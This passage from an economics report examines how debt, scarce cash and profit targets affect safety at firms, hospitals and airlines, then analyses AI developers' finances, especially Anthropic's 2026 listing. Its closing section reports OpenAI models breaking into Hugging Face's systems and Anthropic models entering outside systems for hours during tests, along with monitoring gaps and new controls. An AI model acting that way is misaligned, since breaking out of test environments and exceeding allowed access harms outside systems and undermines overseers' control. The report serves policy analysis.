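When a fund buys a company, the amount of debt, the owner's horizon, the managers and how they are paid can all change within a few months. Even a perfect comparison with companies that weren't bought out would measure only the combined effect of these changes. To separate the causes, economists have studied companies that had no buyout but ran short of cash, carried more debt than usual or came close to missing a profit target.

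### Cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked the government's injury survey to the accounts of 2,251 listed American companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt was 22 percentage points higher as a share of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. At an average workplace of 353 people, that is a little under one extra injury a year. Injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% more common. Debt predicted injuries one and two years later, but injuries were not linked to later debt, so they probably weren't causing the borrowing.

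The comparison follows each workplace over time, so it accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as how much heavy machinery they use. Heavy machinery is dangerous to work with and also makes good collateral, so it could raise both injuries and debt. But the comparison can't account for changes, such as the arrival of bad managers who both borrow too much and neglect safety. Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

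They therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons that had little to do with safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. When credit markets froze in 2007, companies that happened to have a lot of debt coming due had to find cash to repay it. Between 2002 and 2008 the oil price rose from about $25 a barrel to over $130, which gave oil producers more to spend on their other businesses. In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared the workplaces of exposed companies with similar workplaces at other companies.

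| Event | Exposed workplaces | Change in injury rate | Scaled to a standard change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday | Owned by companies with foreign profits | About −2% | −8.7% |
| 2007–08 credit freeze | Owned by companies with much debt due within a year | About +3% | +11.9% |
| Oil price swings | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | About −3% for each near-tripling of the price | −8.4% |

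The last column shows the expected effect of a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets. The actual changes were about a third of that size, so the researchers got these figures by scaling up the effects they measured.

None of the three tests is very strong alone. In the credit-freeze test, injury trends at the two groups of workplaces already differed before 2007, and the oil test covers just 19 exposed companies. Some of the results are statistically significant only at the 10% level. But benefiting from the tax holiday was almost unrelated to owning oil wells or having debt coming due, so a single hidden trait can't easily explain all three results. Two of the tests also examined whether debt mattered, and in both, injuries responded more to changes in cash at companies with more debt.

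Injuries also cost owners money. Cohn and Wardlaw very roughly estimated the cost to a company at $99,000 per injury, in higher wages for risky work, lost production and insurance. A company short of cash may therefore be passing up safety spending that would pay for itself. This differs from debt overhang because the company may want to make the improvement but be unable to fund it.

Other studies of debt and workplace safety have had mixed results. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a study by Nie and Zhao that found more deaths in Chinese coal mines whose owners had more debt. They also cite Filer and Golbe (2003), who found fewer safety violations at American companies with more debt, as Jensen might have predicted. Filer and Golbe's study was small, did not follow the same workplaces over time, and counted violations instead of injuries.

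### Recalls, lenders and metal prices

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, were also more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Their tests include two sudden drops in an industry's cash flow caused by outside events. Like Cohn and Wardlaw, they also examined companies that had a lot of debt coming due when the financial crisis began, and found that these companies had more recalls.

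Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they depend on companies' decisions to announce defects as well as on the defects themselves. Carrier Management (2022) describes a study by Ball and Mills of 584 voluntary recalls at 125 listed companies that make consumer products. Recalls were 77% more likely in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure. Ball thinks light regulation lets companies time their recalls to avoid blame, and a new chief executive can blame a defect on their predecessor. If recalls rose after a buyout, the new managers might only be admitting to old defects. Debt could instead lower the count, if a company short of cash delays an expensive recall.

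Lenders can also add to the pressure when they enforce a covenant. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries and illnesses rose when creditors intervened after a company broke a covenant, and attributes the rise to cost cuts the creditors imposed. Companies that break covenants are usually already in financial trouble, which could explain some of the rise. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that lenders will protect safety because an accident could cost them money.

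More money doesn't always make work safer. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied how changes in world metal prices affected safety at American mines. Higher prices bring in cash, but they also make it more expensive to stop digging for a repair. On balance, injuries and safety violations rose substantially when prices did. Injuries fell only when a price change raised a mine's cash flow without making its own production more valuable. A shortage of cash is therefore one danger among several, and a booming company can neglect safety because it is too busy.

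### Hospitals whose banks cut back

The best evidence that tight credit harms people comes from hospitals, because the change in lending began at their banks. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve began testing whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Tested banks cut back on risky loans, and hospitals are risky borrowers. *Merchants of death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2022) compared hospitals that had borrowed from a tested bank with other hospitals between 2010 and 2016. The Federal Reserve chose banks by size, so its choice did not depend on how well their hospital customers treated patients.

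New loans to the affected hospitals were 36% smaller, and their interest rates were 0.63 to 0.75 percentage points higher. With a 0.75-point increase, the average affected hospital would pay an extra $1.08 million a year, or 13.5% of an average hospital's profit. The hospitals recovered this money from patients. Their profits rose by between $1.08 million and $1.42 million, and they filled each bed for eight more days a year. In the 15 states with detailed records, admissions rose by about 5%, mostly among people with milder conditions, while the number of doctors treating them stayed the same.

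Care got worse. Aghamolla and colleagues tracked six standard treatments, such as unblocking a heart attack patient's artery within 90 minutes of arrival. For five of the six, the share of patients who didn't get the treatment rose by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points, from averages between 3.2% and 6.5%. Patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia became 0.3 percentage points more likely to return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days.

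Pneumonia deaths rose by 9.6%, which the researchers calculate as 859 more deaths a year across all the affected hospitals. Some of the increase came from having more patients, not from worse care. But the death rate among pneumonia patients also rose, even though the hospitals were admitting patients who were less ill on average. The increase in heart failure deaths was not statistically significant, and many hospitals reported too few deaths from heart attacks or heart failure for a good test.

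The bank tests harmed hospitals by making credit scarcer and more expensive. The harm was greatest at hospitals that relied heavily on bank loans or had little cash in reserve. The tests did not bring new owners, new managers, a planned sale or more debt, and the affected hospitals' liabilities fell.

These results are worse than those from some hospital buyouts. Gao, Sevilir and Kim, who used similar Medicare measures, found no significant rise in readmissions or pneumonia deaths. Perhaps a fund protects a hospital from its lenders by putting in more money, at least while the fund expects a profit. Neither study tested that explanation.

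### Airlines

Records of airlines' finances and accidents are unusually complete. Even privately owned American airlines must disclose their financial results, and the National Transportation Safety Board logs every accident, from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane.

Rose studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, using operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) to measure their financial health. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

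When Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years, the link between profit and safety became stronger. This comparison removes lasting differences in competence, so the result counts against the explanation that some managers are simply good at both making money and avoiding crashes. The link appears mainly at smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 2% to 3% fewer accidents. At the largest airlines, profit made no clear difference, possibly because regulators watched them more closely.

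Rose measured profit before interest, so this result reflects profitability and not debt. Rose also compared how easily airlines could pay their interest with how many *incidents* they reported. Incidents are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. Among small airlines, those that could pay more easily reported more incidents, the opposite of what we would expect if debt made airlines less safe. Airlines may differ in how honestly they report incidents, and Rose found the result hard to interpret.

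Dionne and colleagues (1997) objected to using profit at all. An airline that skimps on maintenance looks more profitable until something goes wrong, so a high margin may be a sign of neglect. The objection is fair, but this flaw would tend to hide the pattern Rose found rather than create it.

Dionne and colleagues used debt instead. In theory, debt can either weaken or strengthen owners' incentive to prevent accidents. It lets them pass some of an accident's cost to lenders, but it also makes an accident more likely to bankrupt the company and wipe out what they have left. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the study found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines with negative equity, which owed more than their assets were worth. The earlier example of the safety program has a similar threshold.

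Phillips and Sertsios separated financial distress from bankruptcy. They estimated each airline's chance of default and compared it with how often the airline mishandled bags or ran late. Service got worse as default became more likely, but after an airline filed for bankruptcy, its service was better than during the distress before the filing. Poor service can itself push an airline toward default, so they used the kind of assets each airline owned as an instrumental variable.

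Airlines' baggage handling and punctuality improved after they filed for bankruptcy. They still had their debts, but the court let them postpone most payments, except those on their aircraft. This suggests that service had suffered because payments were falling due, or because managers couldn't plan beyond the next few months, rather than because of the total amount of debt. Bankruptcy eases the payments and lengthens the planning horizon at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. It also didn't measure safety.

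Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target, according to BYU, where he teaches. For every 10% that an airline's results were above or below the target, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. Madsen doesn't think managers consciously decide to cut safety. People take risks to reach a goal that is close, often without realizing it. An airline that has already missed its target by a wide margin gains nothing from another small cut to safety.

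Madsen's finding is compatible with Rose's in some cases, because Rose used the level of profit, while Madsen used its distance from what the airline had recently achieved. An airline that loses money every year is close to its usual result, so both findings imply that it would have more accidents. If an airline's profits have just collapsed, however, Rose's results suggest that it becomes more dangerous, while Madsen's suggest that it becomes safer.

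Later research has mostly supported the link between profit and safety. Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024), in *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, examined 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and found fewer accidents at profitable airlines. They also found fewer at airlines with well-qualified directors and stable leadership. That makes the financial result harder to interpret, because good directors might produce both the profits and the safety.

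Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, studied the whole American airline industry month by month instead of comparing airlines with one another. Accidents and incidents became more common when fuel prices or short-term interest rates rose. Airlines carry a lot of debt, so higher rates quickly reduce their cash. Stamolampros attributes the pattern to managers' decisions rather than employees' stress, because safety violations helped explain it and employees' online reviews of their jobs did not. But stressed employees can also break safety rules, so the evidence for this explanation is thin.

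A crash may not cost an airline enough to make it resist financial pressure to cut safety spending. Stamolampros cites a 1988 study by Borenstein and Zimmerman, which found that a crash reduced the value of an airline's shares by only about 1% on average.

### Is it the short horizon?

Workplace injuries also follow Madsen's pattern. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found more injuries at companies that exactly met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts. These companies are the most likely to have squeezed out a little extra profit at the last moment. Debt doesn't explain this well, since a company that misses its forecast badly is more likely to have trouble paying its lenders. Stein's model of managers who inflate current earnings fits the finding better.

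In a survey of about 400 American finance executives, published in 2005, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal found that roughly four in five would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project even if it cost the company some value. The survey asked what executives would do, not what they had done, and maintenance covers much more than safety. But the executives are unlikely to have exaggerated their willingness to make these cuts, because admitting it makes them look bad.

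The best evidence that short horizons damage safety concerns quarterly or yearly targets at listed companies. A fund that plans to sell in five years has a different kind of short horizon. A buyout may even relieve the pressure of quarterly targets, which is one explanation for the fall in injuries after buyouts of listed companies and a reason to expect some buyouts to improve safety.

The evidence on whether longer ownership improves safety is indirect. In *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*, a preliminary study of 816 recalls, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013) found fewer recalls at companies with more "dedicated" institutional investors, which hold large stakes for a long time. But those investors also watch managers closely, so either their patience or their supervision could explain the difference. Long-term investors may also prefer companies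 that are already careful.

If short horizons caused the cuts, we would expect them to cluster before a sale, but the buyout studies don't show this. Nursing homes and hospitals cut staff early, and the hospitals had refilled most of the nursing and doctor jobs by the later years, when many funds would be getting ready to sell. The age of the fund that owned a nursing home made no clear difference.

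Early cuts fit debt better than a short horizon as an explanation, because interest payments start on the first day. New managers could also explain them, since they tend to reorganize when they arrive. But early cuts don't rule out a short horizon, because a permanent saving adds the same amount to the sale price whenever the owner makes it, and making it early brings in extra cash before the sale. The buyout studies mostly measure time from the purchase. A better test would measure time back from the sale and compare funds that had to sell soon with funds that could wait.

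### Profit, new managers and weak companies

Gupta and colleagues compared private equity nursing homes only with other for-profit homes, so an ordinary desire for profit can't explain the extra deaths in the private equity homes. It explains more in hospitals, where other for-profit buyers cut nurses and doctors even more than private equity firms did.

Private equity owners may still want profit more intensely than other owners, as Bellon argues about fracking. But this motive is hard to separate from debt and a short horizon, because funds make people pursue profit harder by using loans, planned sales and large shareholdings for managers. Evidence on managers' pay is mixed. Kini and colleagues (2013) found that tying a chief executive's wealth more closely to the share price had no clear effect on recalls. They also found that recalls were more common where the chief executive earned much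 more than the executives one level below, perhaps because those executives took risks to win the top job.

New managers could make safety better or worse. Replacing managers disrupts a company, which might explain why airlines with stable leadership had fewer accidents. But in restaurants, new owners with relevant experience produced the largest improvements. The airport study is the most useful here because it compares funds with other private buyers who had also just taken over. Service improved much more under the funds. New management alone doesn't explain that difference, though it could still account for some of the extra deaths in emergency departments.

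The better buyout studies found little sign that funds were buying companies already in decline. This kind of selection is a bigger problem in studies of debt outside buyouts, because failing companies often borrow to survive. An ideal study would take companies with the same kind of owner and assign more debt to some of them at random. Bhardwaj and colleagues came close in their study of dividends that companies paid with newly borrowed money, but they measured financial distress, not safety.

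### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

Of the possible causes, scarce cash has the strongest evidence behind it. That evidence comes from several unrelated shocks in ordinary workplaces, mines and hospitals, none of which required a change of owner. The effects are modest, usually a few percent, but a few percent of hospital patients is still a large number of people.

The case that debt itself harms safety is weaker. Debt makes a company more likely to run out of cash and appears to make a cash shortage more dangerous. But there is little good evidence that heavy debt harms safety at a company that can comfortably pay its interest.

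A rough calculation from Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate suggests that a buyout that raises a company's debt from 20% to 60% of its assets should increase injuries by about 10%. After buyouts of listed companies, injuries instead fell by 11% to 15%. The calculation applies their estimate to a much larger change in debt than the ordinary changes it was based on. Still, either the other changes in those buyouts outweighed the effect of the debt, or debt that an owner plans for increases injuries less than debt that builds up at a struggling company. Phillips and Sertsios review research that found a similar difference in pricing. Companies in most industries raised their prices after leveraged buyouts, while distressed airlines cut theirs to bring in cash.

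For short horizons, there is moderately good, mostly correlational evidence that profit targets increase accidents and injuries. There is almost no evidence that a planned sale does the same. Owners may cut safety before selling without it showing up in these studies, because the harm would occur under the next owner, after many researchers had stopped counting accidents and injuries.

No study has tested whether debt and a planned sale do more damage together than separately, as they do in the example of the safety program. The closest evidence concerns debt and cash. Injuries responded more to changes in cash at indebted companies, and nursing homes that already had large liabilities cut staff more after a buyout. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about a heavily indebted company that loses revenue than about one whose owner only plans to sell.

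## How are AI developers financed, and how far does this resemble a buyout?

Anthropic and OpenAI have raised large sums from investors, and neither was bought with borrowed money. Their heaviest obligations are *fixed commitments*, payments they have contracted to make regardless of revenue, mostly for computing capacity. Such commitments can leave a company short of cash even if it has little debt, and cash shortages are the best-supported cause of safety problems.

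Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the best-documented case. On October 26, 2026, it filed a prospectus for its stock market listing, and it amended the prospectus three times before the shares began trading, so its accounts and many of its contracts are public.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic roughly breaks even on its operations. The second- and third-quarter figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

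| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two items. It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

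The company's net loss for the first half of the year was far larger, at $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, it had to record a bigger liability, but no money left the company. Cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of the filing and still had $131 billion of it.

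Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its public offering and about $26.0 billion from a separate sale of shares to seven chip and cloud companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). This brings its cash to roughly $249 billion, ignoring anything it has earned or spent since the filing.

### How much has it promised to pay?

Press reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, mostly because they count different things. The newest figure, $900.9 billion, covers purchases and leases, most of them for computing and supporting infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). An amendment eight days earlier gave $895.4 billion for the same categories.

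The lower figures each cover part of this total. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, gives $321.4 billion for leases that Anthropic had signed but not started as of June 30. Those leases and the cloud purchases add up to about $796 billion, which probably explains Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion.

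*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes the $417 billion as future leases for computing and infrastructure. Adding the $475 billion of cloud purchases gives $892 billion, very close to the total of $895.4 billion. So the $417 billion is probably the lease portion of that total, including leases signed after June. The only evidence for this is that the sums nearly match.

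| Figure | What it appears to count |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Leases for computing and infrastructure |
| $475 billion | Cloud purchases |
| $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Cloud purchases and the leases signed by June 30 |
| $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases, in the November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | All purchases and leases, in the November 10 amendment |

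Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The next table divides these amounts by its cash and by its annual revenue, which is taken to be $68 billion, four times its third-quarter revenue.

| Commitments | Divided by cash before listing | Divided by cash after listing | Divided by annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due within 12 months: $70.7 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
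| Through 2030: $451.6 billion | 3.4 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Total: $900.9 billion | 6.9 | 3.6 | 13.3 |

If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing today, the company would take in about $288 billion and owe $452 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. It could cover the gap from its cash and have about $85 billion left for salaries and everything else. If revenue instead fell by half and stayed there, the cash would run out in the first half of 2030 even if the company paid no salaries. This calculation assumes no new funding or commitments and treats each obligation as due in cash when Anthropic incurs it.

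Some of Anthropic's obligations are firmer than others. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Google $121.3 billion. It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the capacity arrives, so a delayed data center also delays payment. A contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

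Anthropic's commitments to suppliers far exceed its contracted revenue. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, around 1% of what Anthropic has committed to spend. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

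Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. This rule is cautious if the forecasts are good, but forecasting is hard for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

### How a separate company buys the chips

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. For one large group of chips, a separate company does the borrowing and buying:

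1. The separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, borrows about $35 billion from investors.
2. It spends the money on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.
3. It leases the chips to Anthropic, which runs them in data centers.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, or if the lease ends before the loans are repaid, the lenders have to recover the rest by selling or re-leasing used chips.

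Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that in June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone had arranged the deal's debt and were selling it to other investors. The debt consisted of roughly $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. Holders of the senior A notes are repaid first, while holders of the junior B notes take the first losses, normally in return for a higher interest rate.

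Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, backs the senior notes with a *residual value guarantee*, a promise to cover the shortfall if the chips are later worth less than an agreed amount. Cape Fear Advisors put the guaranteed debt at $29 billion, leaving about $6 billion unguaranteed.

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying early in the lease, while the vehicle still owed the full $35 billion, and the chips sold for only $12 billion. If Broadcom's guarantee covered all of the guaranteed debt, the lenders holding that debt would get $12 billion from the sale and $17 billion from Broadcom. The other lenders would lose their $6 billion, except for any unpaid rent the vehicle could recover from Anthropic.

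Because of Broadcom's guarantee, an accident that ruined Anthropic would cost the guaranteed lenders little, so they have little reason to ask about safety. Broadcom itself would lose heavily. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom also agreed, in a separate contract, to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips. Broadcom bought shares alongside the listing as well. Holding both debt and shares resembles the strip financing that Jensen described, which reduces a lender's conflict with the owners. But Broadcom's shares carry no votes, and it profits from selling more chips.

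The $42 billion contract also reduces the cash Anthropic needs now by postponing payment in a way that ordinary buyout loans usually don't. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, at a rate of 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. At 9%, $1 billion of rent paid with these notes becomes a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years.

Other funding depends on growth. Google can make $30 billion of its investment conditional on revenue targets, which Anthropic has kept confidential. Madsen found that airlines had the most accidents when they were close to a profit target. Nobody has tested whether a revenue target has a similar effect on an AI developer.

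### OpenAI and the other companies

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or about 70 times its annualized revenue of about $20 billion. The equivalent figure for Anthropic is 13 times. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's revenue and plans may have changed a great deal in a year and the two companies may count commitments differently.

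AI developers inside larger companies can draw on those companies' other businesses for funding. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also has a rocket business and rents computing capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. It listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). Google makes large profits from advertising but still announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

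Meta has used a vehicle similar to the one that owns Anthropic's chips. In October 2025 it agreed that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of a $27 billion data center project in Louisiana, which Meta would lease. Meta itself gave the residual value guarantee, so it would bear most of the loss if it left and the buildings had lost value, whereas in the TPU deal much of that loss would fall on a supplier.

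Heavy conventional borrowing is more common among companies that rent out computing capacity. Oracle had more than $100 billion of debt in late 2025 and reported $248 billion of future lease commitments, mostly for data centers. CoreWeave had an operating profit of $52 million in the third quarter of 2025 and interest expense of $311 million. On these year-old figures, CoreWeave resembles an indebted buyout company much more than Anthropic does. Neither Oracle nor CoreWeave is a leading developer of AI models, so their debts matter for safety mainly through the reliability of their data centers and the payments they need from developers.

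### Who controls Anthropic, and when can they sell?

A buyout fund usually controls the company outright. At Anthropic, control and financial interest are partly separate. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three unusual features:

- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.
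- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to shareholders.

The cloud and chip companies that invested in Anthropic mostly hold non-voting shares, so they can't use votes to make it cut costs or release a model sooner. Their influence comes from contracts, such as the terms on Google's $30 billion.

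Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Founders and employees own shares, so they have a financial interest that the trustees lack. But they may care more about safety than an outside shareholder would, and the founders can ignore a falling share price without fear that a hostile buyer will replace them.

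Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion. The roughly 13.4 billion shares outstanding were worth only $1.1 trillion at that price, so the higher figure presumably includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those it owes to employees.

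The price has swung widely since then. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell below $83 within a week (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). They closed at $91.88 on December 4 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

Most existing shareholders have to wait before selling. Employees, former employees and directors other than the founders could together sell up to about 315 million shares on the first day, subject to a cap of 10% of that group's holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the later dates:

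| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| December 15 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| January 19 | Up to 353 million |
| February 2 | Up to 353 million |
| Shortly after the 2026 annual results | About 1.7 billion |
| Over the following months | The rest of about 15.5 billion |

Several of these dates fall soon after Anthropic reports its results, so employees and investors who want to sell will benefit if those results look good. In Stein's model, managers distort their decisions more when they plan to sell more of their stock at the current price. By that reasoning, Anthropic's staff will be most tempted to favor current revenue in the coming year. But this is an inference from a model of managers, and the founders, who make the largest decisions, weren't eligible for the first-day sale. Stein also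 expected less pressure at companies whose value depends on an unfinished product.

### How close is this to a buyout?

Anthropic most resembles a bought-out company in its fixed payments. Like a nursing home after a sale-leaseback, it has to pay its landlords and suppliers even if customers leave. Some of its power contracts last 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases, so it may owe money for electricity long after its current chips are obsolete.

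If all of Anthropic's commitments counted as debt, its leverage would be close to that of a typical buyout. It would owe about $650 billion after subtracting its cash, while its shares were worth about $1.23 trillion on December 4. Debt would then make up 35% of the two combined, compared with 38% in the median US buyout of 2025. This crude measure overstates Anthropic's leverage, because most of its commitments pay for computing it has yet to receive and can use to earn revenue, whereas a buyout company's debt pays for a purchase that has already happened. The measure could also change quickly with the share price, rising to 51% if the price halved.

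Anthropic differs greatly from the typical buyout company in its cash reserves. It could pay the next year's commitments more than three times over from those reserves, while the typical buyout company has to pay its interest from current earnings. The hospitals and employers that allowed safety to worsen when credit tightened had no comparable reserves.

Unlike a dividend recapitalization, Anthropic's public offering brought money into the company. Anthropic received 98% of the proceeds, and existing shareholders who sold stock received the rest, about $2 billion.

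No fund has to sell the whole of Anthropic by a certain date, and its founders could keep control for decades. That should lengthen the company's horizon. But if the founders neglect a hazard, outside shareholders can't easily remove them, whereas a buyout fund can replace managers who do the same.

The buyout studies mostly measured what happened after owners cut staff or other costs, whereas a fast-growing AI developer is also probably more tempted to shorten testing so that a model can start earning revenue sooner. In the earlier buyout example, each dollar the owner cut from annual costs added ten dollars to the sale price. On December 4, investors valued Anthropic at about 18 times its annual revenue. If that ratio held, an extra $1 billion of annual revenue would add about $18 billion to its market value, far more than it could gain by dismissing some safety researchers. Mowshowitz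 adds that Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to speed up its own research, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails.

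## What have AI developers done when caution was costly?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped training some of their most advanced models for weeks, although rivals were close behind and both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. A year earlier, critics had mostly complained about rushed tests and late safety reports.

### Safety spending

None of the leading AI developers appears to publish the share of its budget, staff or computing power that it spends on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but gives no number. A number would also be hard to interpret, because a company could count some of the same work as either safety or product development. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to paying customers.

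In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise didn't cover capacity acquired later, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI added more. For example, if a company has 100 units of computing power, promises 20 and then grows to 1,000, the promised share falls to 2%.

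OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even that. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received its 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute. OpenAI had published no schedule or running total, so outsiders couldn't check the promise until people left and talked about it.

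The firmest recent figures are numbers of people. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In a November article, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the same reporter describes two further groups. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. (Alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend.)

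Many of these people came from the teams that make Anthropic's models more capable, so the company gave up something valuable. But Anthropic may hire replacements, and we can't tell from the transfers how many people worked on safety before.

Some of the new security work also protects Anthropic's own business. It aims to prevent theft of the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. A stolen model could do great harm to outsiders, but the weights are also Anthropic's most valuable asset, so its owners have more reason to pay for this work than for precautions that only benefit strangers.

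### Monitoring

AI developers monitor their models during training and testing so people can step in when a model does something dangerous. Stein's theory predicts that managers will cut this kind of running cost first, because outsiders can't see it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the investigation uncovered a problem in OpenAI's training that had gone unnoticed for months. OpenAI then added tools meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

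A review by researchers from two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal activity. METR published the review in October 2026. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to cover every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its most capable models.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that four Anthropic models got into outside computer systems during security tests, because someone had wrongly left the test environment connected to the internet. The unauthorized sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours, which suggests nobody was watching closely enough to stop them sooner. Anthropic later built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic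 from its computing clusters by default.

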